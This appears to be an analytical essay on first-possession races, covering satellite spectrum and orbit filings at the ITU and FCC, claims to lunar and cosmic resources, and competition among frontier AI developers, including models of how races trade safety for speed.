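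Nobody can own a layer of low Earth orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming sovereignty there. But a company that fills a layer with satellites gains some control over it in practice. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), says every other operator will have to manoeuvre around those satellites. A company has to launch satellites to gain this control, whereas it can get priority for frequencies through paperwork.

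### A million satellites on paper

In *One million (paper) satellites*, Falle, Wright and colleagues (2023) counted the constellations of ten or more satellites that governments filed with the ITU from 2017 to 2022. They found more than 300, with over a million satellites in total, more than 115 times the number then operating. The largest was Cinnamon-937, a constellation of 337,320 satellites that Rwanda filed in 2021. Media reports linked it to E-Space, a French company. In 2023 France filed for another 116,640 satellites for E-Space, which left it unclear how many the company meant to launch.

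Falle and colleagues think many of these satellites will probably never fly. Some projects will run out of money or fail technically. Other filings may be meant to impress investors, to get rights that a company can sell, or to keep an option open. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, a company acting for Tonga filed for positions in the high orbit used by television satellites and leased them to foreign operators.

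Companies also file through several countries, much as data centre developers apply to several utilities. Norway, Germany and the United States have filed for SpaceX, and Britain, France and Mexico for its competitor OneWeb. Countries differ in the fees they charge and how closely they check a filing, so companies may choose lenient ones. Falle and colleagues tried to leave repeated filings out of their count, but the database doesn't record what companies intended, so this evidence doesn't show how many of the million satellites were paper claims.

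The filings have continued. In December 2025 China filed for nearly 200,000 more satellites.

The ITU had already tried to limit such claims. An operator has seven years to start using its frequencies, but a single satellite is enough to meet this deadline, as Zhang (2022) explains in *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems*. An ITU list appears to show that three constellations of 1,584 satellites each met it with one satellite. In 2019 the ITU therefore added milestones. Operators in certain frequency bands must launch 10 percent of a constellation within nine years, half within twelve and all within fourteen.

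Falle and colleagues doubt that the milestones deter speculation, because governments filed for more than 900,000 of the million satellites after the ITU adopted the milestones. These filings are good evidence that distant deadlines don't discourage filing, but they can't show whether the deadlines will remove paper claims later, since none of those constellations had reached a deadline by 2022.

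### SpaceX asks for a million

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC to launch up to a million satellites as data centres, a system it now calls Starmind. Three days later it announced it was buying the AI company xAI, according to Milbank's *February 2026 Space Business Review* (2026). SpaceX already had more than 10,000 satellites, the largest constellation in history, and was asking for about a hundred times as many.

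SpaceX asked to skip the processing round and to be exempt from the FCC's milestones and from its bond, a financial guarantee that a company forfeits if it misses a milestone, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX argued that these rules exist to stop companies from hoarding frequencies, which Starmind could not do. It said the satellites would send nearly all their data by laser and use radio only as a backup. They would not interfere with other systems or claim protection from interference, so SpaceX argued that they could not keep anyone else out.

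This is a good argument about frequencies, but it doesn't address orbits, where a satellite obstructs others whether or not its owner has priority.

On July 22, 2026, while the application was pending, the FCC adopted new rules for all constellations, with easier terms for those that don't join a processing round. The table is based on the FCC's order and on a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026).

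| | Old rule | New rule, in a processing round | New rule, outside a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 7 years |
| 10 percent | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 9 years |
| Half | 6 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| All | 9 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| Bond | Rises from $1 million to $5 million | $10 million, shrinking as satellites go up | None |
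| Penalty for missing the halfway deadline | Can't add more satellites | Moves to a later round | Can't add more satellites |

The FCC licensed Starmind on November 25, 2026, on the terms in the last column. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX had asked for a complete exemption from milestones, but the FCC instead gave it twice as long to launch the first half as the old rule allowed.

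SpaceX doesn't have to post a bond either, because the new rules don't require one outside a processing round, as Canales (2026) reports in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*. This probably makes little difference, because the old bond would have cost SpaceX at most $5 million, or $5 per satellite. The new bond is a flat $10 million, so it gives a company no reason to ask for fewer satellites. It would come to only $10 per satellite for a constellation of a million, compared with about $3,100 for one of 3,232, the size of Amazon's.

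The later deadlines matter more. Under the old rule, SpaceX would have needed 500,000 satellites in orbit by November 2032. Now a single satellite lets it keep permission for the full million until November 2035. If it has launched only 20,000 by then, it can't add any more. The ITU's penalty is milder. It cuts a constellation that misses the 10 percent milestone to ten times the number launched, which here would be 200,000. Amazon asked the FCC to use the ITU's version, but the FCC refused.

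The licence has other limits. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use its frequencies only for backup and emergencies, and must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference. The satellites can fly no higher than 1,002 km, although SpaceX asked for up to 2,000 km. Canales adds that the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 km, but SpaceX plans to put nearly all the satellites higher than that. SpaceX will presumably need further approval before it can launch most of them.

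### Is Starmind a paper claim?

If SpaceX only just met the 2038 milestone, it would have to launch 250,000 satellites a year for the next two years to finish on time. Canales calculates that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. At that rate, each launch would have to carry about 1,700 satellites. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, puts each satellite's size at 70 to 75 metres, about the length of a Boeing 747.

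Regulators could approve more launches, but the business case is also uncertain. Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026) cites a Reuters report that SpaceX warned investors its orbital computing plans are unproven and may never be commercially viable. The four independent cost models Canales reviewed put the cost of computing in orbit at roughly one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. He expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch figures are hard to dispute.

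Still, SpaceX builds its own rockets and satellites and now owns an AI company that could use the computing power. It seems to have a real plan to launch some of the Starmind satellites and to have claimed the rest without one.

Amazon told the FCC that SpaceX's application was speculative and that it would harm competition. Both objections can be true, because an unused claim can still block a rival, as a request for grid capacity can. SpaceX called them contradictory in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). Its better reply was that a licence without priority can't block anyone's use of frequencies.

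Viasat similarly warned that the new rules' longer deadlines would tempt companies to inflate their constellations, leaving smaller operators to plan around satellites that might never exist. The FCC answered that a company outside a processing round has no priority to hoard and must pay regulatory fees every year. SpaceX itself argued that longer deadlines would encourage speculative applications from companies that do have priority, and the FCC kept the six- and nine-year deadlines for those companies.

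### If the satellites are real

Crowding would be worst if SpaceX actually built its constellation, since satellites that exist only on paper can't collide with anything. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that Starmind would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. It got this figure by drawing a tube 1 km wide around each planned orbit and adding up the volumes.

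The arithmetic is right, but volume is a poor measure of how much the satellites would obstruct others. In one group of orbits, about 700 km up, SpaceX plans rings of 11,131 satellites each. The satellites would be about 4 km apart and moving at 7.5 km a second, so one would pass any point on the ring roughly every half second. A satellite at the same altitude in a differently tilted orbit would cross the ring twice per orbit.

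SpaceX also pointed to its record of launching more than 10,000 of its own satellites and over 1,000 for customers without much trouble finding a clear time to launch. It said that only one of its satellites in orbit was inactive. It publishes its satellites' predicted positions about once an hour so that others can avoid them. This record is reassuring about a constellation of 10,000 satellites, but less so about one of a million. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed in orbit, there would be 10,000 dead satellites, about as many as SpaceX now operates.

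SpaceX would have good reason to prevent this because, like an oil firm that holds most of a field, it would bear most of the damage itself. But it would not bear the harm to people who use the sky in other ways. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the licence, which it expects to undermine decades of federal investment in telescopes. SpaceX said it aims to keep its satellites below the brightness limit that astronomers recommend. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, so it did not weigh them against the benefits.

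### Amazon misses a milestone

The FCC's old rule required Amazon to have 1,616 of its 3,232 internet satellites in orbit by July 30, 2026. In January, Amazon asked for two more years. In March, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that Amazon would fall about 1,000 satellites short and should worry about that instead of filing petitions against its competitors.

In June the FCC waived the deadline on the condition that any satellite Amazon launches after July 30 has no priority until March 2028 (Stan, 2026, *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment but strips*). Until then, Amazon must make sure these satellites don't interfere with rival systems, including SpaceX's. Amazon must still have the whole constellation in orbit by July 2029.

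Strict deadlines make most sense for claims that can keep others out. Amazon, which had priority over later systems, was penalised even though it had hundreds of satellites in orbit. SpaceX has no such priority and needs only one by 2033.

The penalty was also more useful than the one in the old rule, which would have stopped Amazon from adding satellites and left SpaceX with a weaker competitor. A regulator is more likely to impose a moderate penalty than one that would severely damage a real project. Similarly, under the July rules, constellations in a processing round now lose their place in the order if they miss the halfway deadline. The FCC may soon have to decide how to handle Amazon's final deadline as well. Canales reported in November that the rocket meant to carry nearly half the constellation was out of service after a failure, and that Amazon's other booked launches could not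 complete the constellation by 2029.

### Why milestones don't stop paper claims

Milestones do little to discourage a company from filing for satellites that it doesn't expect to launch. If it misses the deadline, it loses only the permission for satellites it was never going to build, whereas breaking a contract with AEP Ohio is expensive.

Milestones can end a paper claim, but currently only after a long time. The FCC has shortened one of the waits. It now sends a company's plans to the ITU before the company applies for a licence, and will withdraw them if the company doesn't apply within two years, down from the four the FCC originally proposed.

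Shorter launch deadlines would clear out paper claims sooner. But a company that must launch half its satellites in six years or lose the right to launch the rest has a reason to launch them before they are worth the money, much like a settler who claims land too early. Those satellites could crowd the orbit for everyone. For a constellation without priority, the FCC's long schedule may therefore be better.

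Falle and colleagues suggest other remedies, including limits on the size of a constellation, higher fees for large filings, and bonds that operators get back once they have removed their satellites from orbit. A fee or bond for each satellite would give companies a reason to ask only for what they expected to use. Returning the bond after removal would discourage them from leaving dead satellites in orbit. But ITU members have previously rejected fees meant to discourage excessive filing, and the ITU makes its rules by consensus, so the countries behind the largest filings would have to agree.

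## Claims to the Moon, asteroids and beyond

Governments license satellites, but nobody has clear authority to allocate mining sites on the Moon or asteroids. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not mention mining, though it bars countries from appropriating these bodies "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation" or in any other way (quoted in *Is Space the New Wild West of the 21st Century*, 2024).

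In 2015 the United States passed a law aimed partly at reassuring investors, according to *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021). It lets Americans own, transport, use and sell minerals they collect in space (*Property and sovereignty in space*). Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates also license space mining, while Russia and China defend space as common property (Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos* (2025)). The Moon Agreement of 1979, which the major space powers never joined, went further than the Outer Space Treaty and declared the Moon the heritage of all mankind. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* notes that this made it possible for countries without space programmes to claim a share of the proceeds.

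The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020 and dozens of countries have signed. The signatories accept the American position that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also accept "safety zones", areas around a site where other operators should coordinate with the one already there. A zone is meant to be temporary and no larger than the work requires, and others keep their right of access.

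### Owning the ice but not the ground

A company can therefore own lunar ice once it digs the ice up, but the treaty prevents it from making an exclusive claim to the deposit, as The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of “space resources”* explains. This is close to the rule of capture. Suppose a company spends $200 million surveying craters and finds a rich deposit. A rival can land nearby and dig into the same deposit without paying for the survey. That risk gives the first company less reason to search and more reason to dig fast.

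Ice stays where it is, so nobody can drain it from a distance as oil firms did with oil. A safety zone may also keep a rival away from the best part of the deposit. But if larger operations get larger zones, a company can hold more ground by spreading out its equipment and keeping it running, even when the equipment isn't useful.

Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, suggests that landing on an asteroid might be enough to own it, along the lines of modern mining claims. This would protect the finder, but it would also encourage people to land long before they had any use for the asteroid, because a cheap lander could claim a large amount of metal.

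In *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that presidential orders and stronger property rights could double private investment in space in eight years. Such an increase would not prove that the rights were well designed, because investment also includes money that rivals spend on getting somewhere too early.

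For now the contest is mainly between governments. Brookings Register reports that there is no viable way to profit from bringing space resources back to Earth. The Belfer Center describes the Moon's south pole as the focus of competition between the United States and China. Scientists believe that craters there that never get sunlight contain ice, and a few nearby ridges are lit most of the time, which makes them good places for solar panels. Both countries plan bases in the region, and good sites are scarce. Whoever sets up first could announce a safety zone, but China has not signed the Accords, and the treaty only obliges countries to consult each other if their activities might interfere.

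### How a short lead could become permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill, who works with the research group Forethought, thinks AI could enormously raise the stakes of races for resources in space. Forethought studies what very rapid AI progress would mean, and its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists these races among the challenges such progress could bring. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that a country or company that captured a large part of the Sun's energy could outgrow all the others without fighting them, because the Sun puts out more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

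The argument depends on industry in space being able to expand by itself. Today every machine in space has to come from Earth. If AI could design and run machines that mined asteroids and built more machines, a small initial shipment might be enough to start that expansion. An industry that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. Nobody has built anything like this, and MacAskill expects it only after AI has greatly sped up research.

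Being early must also give a lasting advantage. Suppose two powers start with identical equipment, one a year before the other, and both double it at the same rate until everything is owned. If each keeps what it takes, their final shares depend on how quickly they double.

| Time to double | Size of the leader compared with the follower | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
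| 6 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

A year's lead is therefore decisive only if growth is very fast, which the argument assumes AI would make possible.

The leader may have other advantages. A November 2026 podcast episode, summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord*, discusses scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, and material already in space that doesn't need to be launched. It also considers whether SpaceX's Starship could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that to exclude rivals.

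The last condition is that nobody else steps in. MacAskill calls the likely outcome "seizers keepers". American policy is permissive, and it is unclear which private uses of space would break the treaty. MacAskill thinks governments may realise that large-scale expansion is coming only a few years before it happens.

### Hanson's race between the stars

MacAskill's other concern is the resources outside the solar system, which are nearly all the resources there are. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled how competition might shape a race for them. In his model, colonists settle at a star, use what they find there to build an economy, and then launch "seeds", craft that can found new colonies. An unoccupied star belongs to whoever reaches it first. Hanson thought it would be especially hard to enforce property rights against craft moving at a substantial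 fraction of the speed of light.

If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the trip, it founds N/A new colonies on average. With 1,000 seeds and a one-in-ten chance of survival, that is 100 colonies. Colonists with such a surplus can launch sooner with fewer seeds, or fly faster and lose more of them on the way, and still spread. Those who do so pull ahead and claim the next stars. Others then have to go faster still to overtake them, and this continues until N/A falls to 1, for example when a colony launches 500 seeds and only one survives. At that point the frontier is moving as fast as it can without dying out.

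As in Barzel's race for land, Hanson's colonists use up their surplus to arrive early, but they don't need to calculate or even want a race. Any who prefer to stay and build something lasting fall behind, so the descendants of those who hurried end up populating the frontier.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the frontier would use whatever supports fast growth and abandon the rest, so the share of resources they would waste is uncertain. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the scale of the waste "pretty unclear", because nobody knows whether colonists could quickly turn most of a star's energy into extra speed.

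Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argued that it becomes too late to restrain the race once economic growth near Earth slows, because colonists who are far enough away can then ignore threats from home. While growth is still fast, people near Earth can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Hanson claimed only that there was at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants.

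His result also depends on many generations of short hops, which give selection time to work. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considered craft that fly straight to distant galaxies with few stops. If two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a faster craft to every target and take everything. It also has little reason to rush. Over a billion light-years, going faster by one billionth of the speed of light makes up for leaving a year later, so a group that waits for better technology can arrive sooner. The poorer group might do better to launch early and in secret, which fits the earlier result that secrecy encourages races.

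Sandberg assumed that nobody could profitably seize a settled galaxy, because its owners could destroy the resources before an invader got them. Under that assumption, first possession is secure between galaxies, but we can infer little from this about the solar system, where rivals share a planet.

### Would Earth settle it first?

One power might come to dominate before any race for the solar system begins, with little need for resources from asteroids. MacAskill himself argues that whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could become something like a world government, since its AI might soon do more than 99 percent of all work. Industry also has plenty of room to grow on Earth. The sunlight reaching the planet is several thousand times the energy people now use, enough for about 13 more doublings. If industry doubled every month, a power with a year's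 lead could complete nearly all of those doublings before its rival began.

Sunlight on Earth falls mostly on places that somebody owns or on seas that navies patrol. A leader that wanted more territory would have to buy it, negotiate for it or fight for it. In space it could take what it wanted, which is why MacAskill worries about a takeover without a war. Space therefore seems to matter most if several strong powers survive the arrival of advanced AI and still respect one another's borders. The ForeWord episode considers whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

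The leader would also have to defend what it took. A young space industry would depend on launch sites, control centres and owners on the ground. The episode lists jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites among the ways rivals could fight back. Rivals would have about 30 years to act before the industry grew a billionfold if it doubled every year, but only two and a half years if it doubled every month. A legal title would not protect the leader from these attacks, so possession would rest on force, as Haddock said it always does.

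### Dividing the gold fields

People have divided valuable land before without a state to enforce the result. The economist John Umbeck studied the California gold rush in *Might Makes Rights* (1981). A carpenter found gold in January 1848, just as the United States was taking California from Mexico. The American military governor soon abolished the Mexican mining laws but did not replace them. He had few soldiers, and many deserted to look for gold.

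Most of the arriving miners were armed and could have fought over every stream, but they held meetings at each site and agreed on rules. The rules typically limited the size of a claim and the number a miner could take, and required him to keep working his claim or lose it. Within those limits, a claim belonged to the first person to take it.

Umbeck argued that a miner would accept an agreement only if it gave him at least as much as he could expect to gain by fighting. Guns made most miners about equally dangerous, so each could insist on land of similar value. If so, claims should have been smaller where the ground was richer, and Umbeck found evidence that they were.

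Karen Clay and Gavin Wright describe a less settled system in *Order Without Law?* (2005). Claim-jumping was common, and the miners' codes dealt as much with when a newcomer could take over a claim as with protecting its holder. The agreements also covered only people with enough force to insist on being included. Settlers drove Native Californians off their land and killed thousands of them.

Umbeck's reasoning weakens MacAskill's worry if the competing powers can do each other serious harm, because they then have reason to divide the solar system and respect the division, even with no government above them. It supports the worry if one power can defeat all the others, who would have nothing to bargain with. In either case, reaching an asteroid first with a small mission would decide little unless it led to a large enough advantage in strength before anyone reacted.

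### Dividing space in advance

Several writers want to settle who gets what before anyone can take it. *Space governance*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this as more promising than relying on delay alone, because delay can require more international agreement than governments will give. Another good reason to negotiate early is that countries that don't yet know who will lead in space can concentrate on the total gain, as oil firms can before they drill.

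*Splitting the sun equally*, a 2026 proposal, would pay everyone a basic income from the Sun's energy, much as Alaska pays its residents from oil revenue. Its author concedes that legal obstacles could do harm early on, when a company that captured even 1 percent of the unused sunlight would make energy very cheap. Imposing a charge only above a certain scale would avoid most of this harm.

The space supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, includes the idea of distributing a tenth of space resources at first, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. This would leave some decisions to later generations. Letting people sell their shares could still concentrate ownership. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply and a few buyers ended up in control.

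Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, compares two existing systems as models for nearer resources. The first would give states mining rights the way the ITU handles frequencies, which could invite paper claims. Ternier leans towards the second, the rules for deep-sea mining. A company applying for a site under those rules may have to survey two areas of similar value, and the international authority keeps one for itself or for developing countries. The company doesn't know which area it will get, so it has no reason to include a poor one.

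MacAskill proposes smaller steps that governments could take now. New laws could make any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. Limits on taking resources could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. He would also make early rules explicitly temporary. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and started negotiating permanent ones five years later.

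The obvious objection to all these plans is that a strong enough country may ignore an agreement. Any party can leave the 1967 Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice, and Saudi Arabia left the Moon Agreement in 2024. Countries can also stay in a treaty but reinterpret it. According to Common Wealth, until recently people took the Outer Space Treaty to forbid all appropriation of space resources.

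*A nightwatchman on every probe* tries to solve this by having every craft that leaves the solar system carry an AI strong enough to control the colony the craft founds. The AI would stop the colonists from seizing other people's stars or breaking rules against wasteful racing, and would let no new craft leave without a copy of itself. Enforcement has to be local because news of a violation in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive.

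The plan has serious drawbacks. A bad rule could last indefinitely, a shared flaw could affect every colony, and the AI would need to watch much of what people did. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules. The plan also depends on whoever controls the first launches agreeing to put the enforcer on board.

The best time to get a promise to share the solar system's resources is while the leader is still unsure of winning. Discussing a deal between the United States and China over AI, MacAskill points out that a guaranteed 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. The same reasoning applies in space. Once one side has clearly won, it no longer needs to share to be sure of a large portion, so an agreement would have to give the others a way to enforce it before then.

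## The race among frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models, have no office where they can file a claim. A company that builds a new kind of model usually can't stop its rivals from building one too. The race among these companies is therefore a first-possession race only if being first lets a company keep something that later companies can't get.

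The prize could be a lead in the market for AI. It could be a head start that grows, because a better model speeds up research on the next one. Or it could be enough power to take things that nobody owns yet, such as the asteroids discussed in the last section. A company may want all three, but a lead would last much longer in some cases than in others.

### A lead in the market

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to the research group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). No model has led for nearly as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top spot has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. These figures track individual models, so a company that replaces its own best model may lead for longer. They also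 don't measure the capability of unreleased models.

Being first has not kept OpenAI ahead in sales either. Its early start with ChatGPT made it look unstoppable until late 2025, but it then lost ground to Google and Anthropic (Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), when OpenAI took in $6.7 billion (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*).

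In Lueck's terms, the market is a flow that companies have to keep capturing. A company's hold on its customers is even less secure than a fisher's hold on a catch, because customers can switch to a better model next month.

A lead would last longer if rivals couldn't copy it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that computing power matters most here. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But followers can save computing power by copying. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Followers can also train a model on a better model's answers, loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation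 makes up for a good part of a tenfold gap in computing power, but not all of it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long copying takes. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and its comparison of Chinese and American models, and on *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests.

| Followers | How far behind the leaders |
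|---|---|
| Open-weight models, October 2025 estimate | About 3 months |
| Open-weight models, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models at cybersecurity tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models on private tests | 8–10 months |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |

The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. Even so, every lag except the longest Chinese one is under a year. However, every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. The few companies with the most computing power seem to have a lasting advantage over the rest, although none of them leads for long.

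### What developers spend

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), but its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). These loss figures apparently exclude staff pay in shares, which brings the second-quarter loss to $12.3 billion. Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter, so heavy losses aren't inevitable for frontier developers.

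OpenAI's losses don't show whether the race is dissipating rents. A settler who claims land too early loses money for years before earning any, and so does a company making a sound long-term investment. The wasted spending is the part that only helps one company beat another.

Some of AI developers' spending surely duplicates their rivals' work. Epoch AI attributes most of the industry's losses to research costs, and rival companies probably run many of the same experiments in secret. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for training their final models, even though they can learn from what the leaders have already done.

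Unlike the race for faster trading links, which leaves the prize the same size, this race gives customers better models sooner. Epoch AI also points out that developers with leads this small will find it hard to keep a market advantage unless they continue to improve. Much of what the developers are losing may therefore be going to customers.

### A lead that grows

In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the leading companies' gains from using AI to speed up AI research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected this to change within a few years, and models have improved a lot since April.

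The economist Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows why such a change would matter. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with the first half of the progress taking about 15 months and the second half only 3.

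Suppose two developers follow this path three months apart. By Gan's formulas, the leader has covered about 4 percent of the distance when the follower starts, and the follower is only halfway when the leader finishes. The same three-month delay therefore produces a much larger gap in capability by the end. The timings are assumptions rather than forecasts, and another scale for capability would give different percentages.

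The follower still finishes three months later, so the leader gains a permanent advantage only if it can do something irreversible in that time. The leader could also widen the gap by using its best model only internally, because rivals then couldn't train their own models on its answers.

### Power to take unowned things

One thing the leader might do is claim resources that belong to nobody. This would be first possession in the plainest sense. For leads about as long as today's, the last section's arithmetic for two powers expanding into space gives these shares:

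| Lead | Leader's share if industry doubles every year | Leader's share if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 52% | 75% |
| 4 months | 56% | 94% |

So leads as short as today's would matter little unless industry grew far faster than it ever has. According to an Epoch AI summary, its researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that predictions about machines around the Sun and near-light-speed spacecraft often rest only on AI becoming more capable. They think forecasters should also work out how hard the machines would be to build.

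### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how a race affects the danger to everyone, rather than who gets what. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is partly luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of disaster.

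A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" toward the winner if another team succeeds. A team with an enmity of 1 would regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, and neither knows even its own capability. If both choose full safety, each has a 50 percent chance of success. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to almost 55 percent, but a tenth of those wins end in disaster, so its chance of success falls to 49.4 percent. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so both keep full safety and there is no risk of disaster.

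If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.5 keeps a safety level of only 0.25, because it would probably lose otherwise. Averaged over all possibilities, the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by 0.25, the follower will give up almost all its safety for a chance to win, because it gets nothing by losing. To stay in front, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. Averaged over the possible leads, the risk of disaster is five in twelve.

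Knowledge raises the danger here because closely matched teams learn that a small cut in safety can decide the race. Teams that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut safety, but this doesn't offset the added danger, since they would have been fully safe without knowing.

The formulas give the following risks of disaster when capability again ranges from 0 to 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
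|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer with less enmity and fewer teams, at least in these cases. The ranking of the last two columns can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little, so that publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own.

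As in Barzel's race for land, a big gap between the two best competitors removes most of the problem. But the best AI model changes about every seven weeks, which suggests that the leading developers are too close for this to help much.

### What later models changed

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what the others do, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Later models drop one of these assumptions, and some of their conclusions are quite different.

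*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of many rounds. In each round, precautions cost money and slow a team down, but the risk of skipping them falls on the team that does so. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and a team caught ignoring safety earns nothing. Both papers assume that the unsafe team bears the loss. This assumption fits ordinary product failures, where an unsafe company can lose its own customers, much better than it fits a disaster that kills the careful and the careless alike.

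*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the risk of that kind of disaster gives a developer no reason to drop out of the race. If a powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe no matter who builds it, a developer that drops out still faces the same 20 percent risk, so only the prize affects its decision. This holds only if dropping out doesn't change the risk. If dropping out gave the remaining developer time to be careful, and the risk fell to 10 percent, a developer would have to weigh that reduction against the prize.

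In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing can't last, and each firm has reason to wait for safety research to catch up, even without government orders.

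The risk of disaster may have to be considerable before firms are better off holding back, though. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced, but by only 5 percent if they kept pace with safety research. Both are better off holding back only if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 5 percent a year, according to Fudenberg and Koh's formula. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they might keep racing at a risk that everyone else would find unacceptable.

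Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict the Armstrong result. The results differ because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. A firm that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, so the rival has less to gain by cheating. In the Armstrong model, teams cannot respond later, so they use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Real developers can respond, but they often can't see what a rival has built until it is released. Publishing progress would probably help most where developers already have some reason to hold back.

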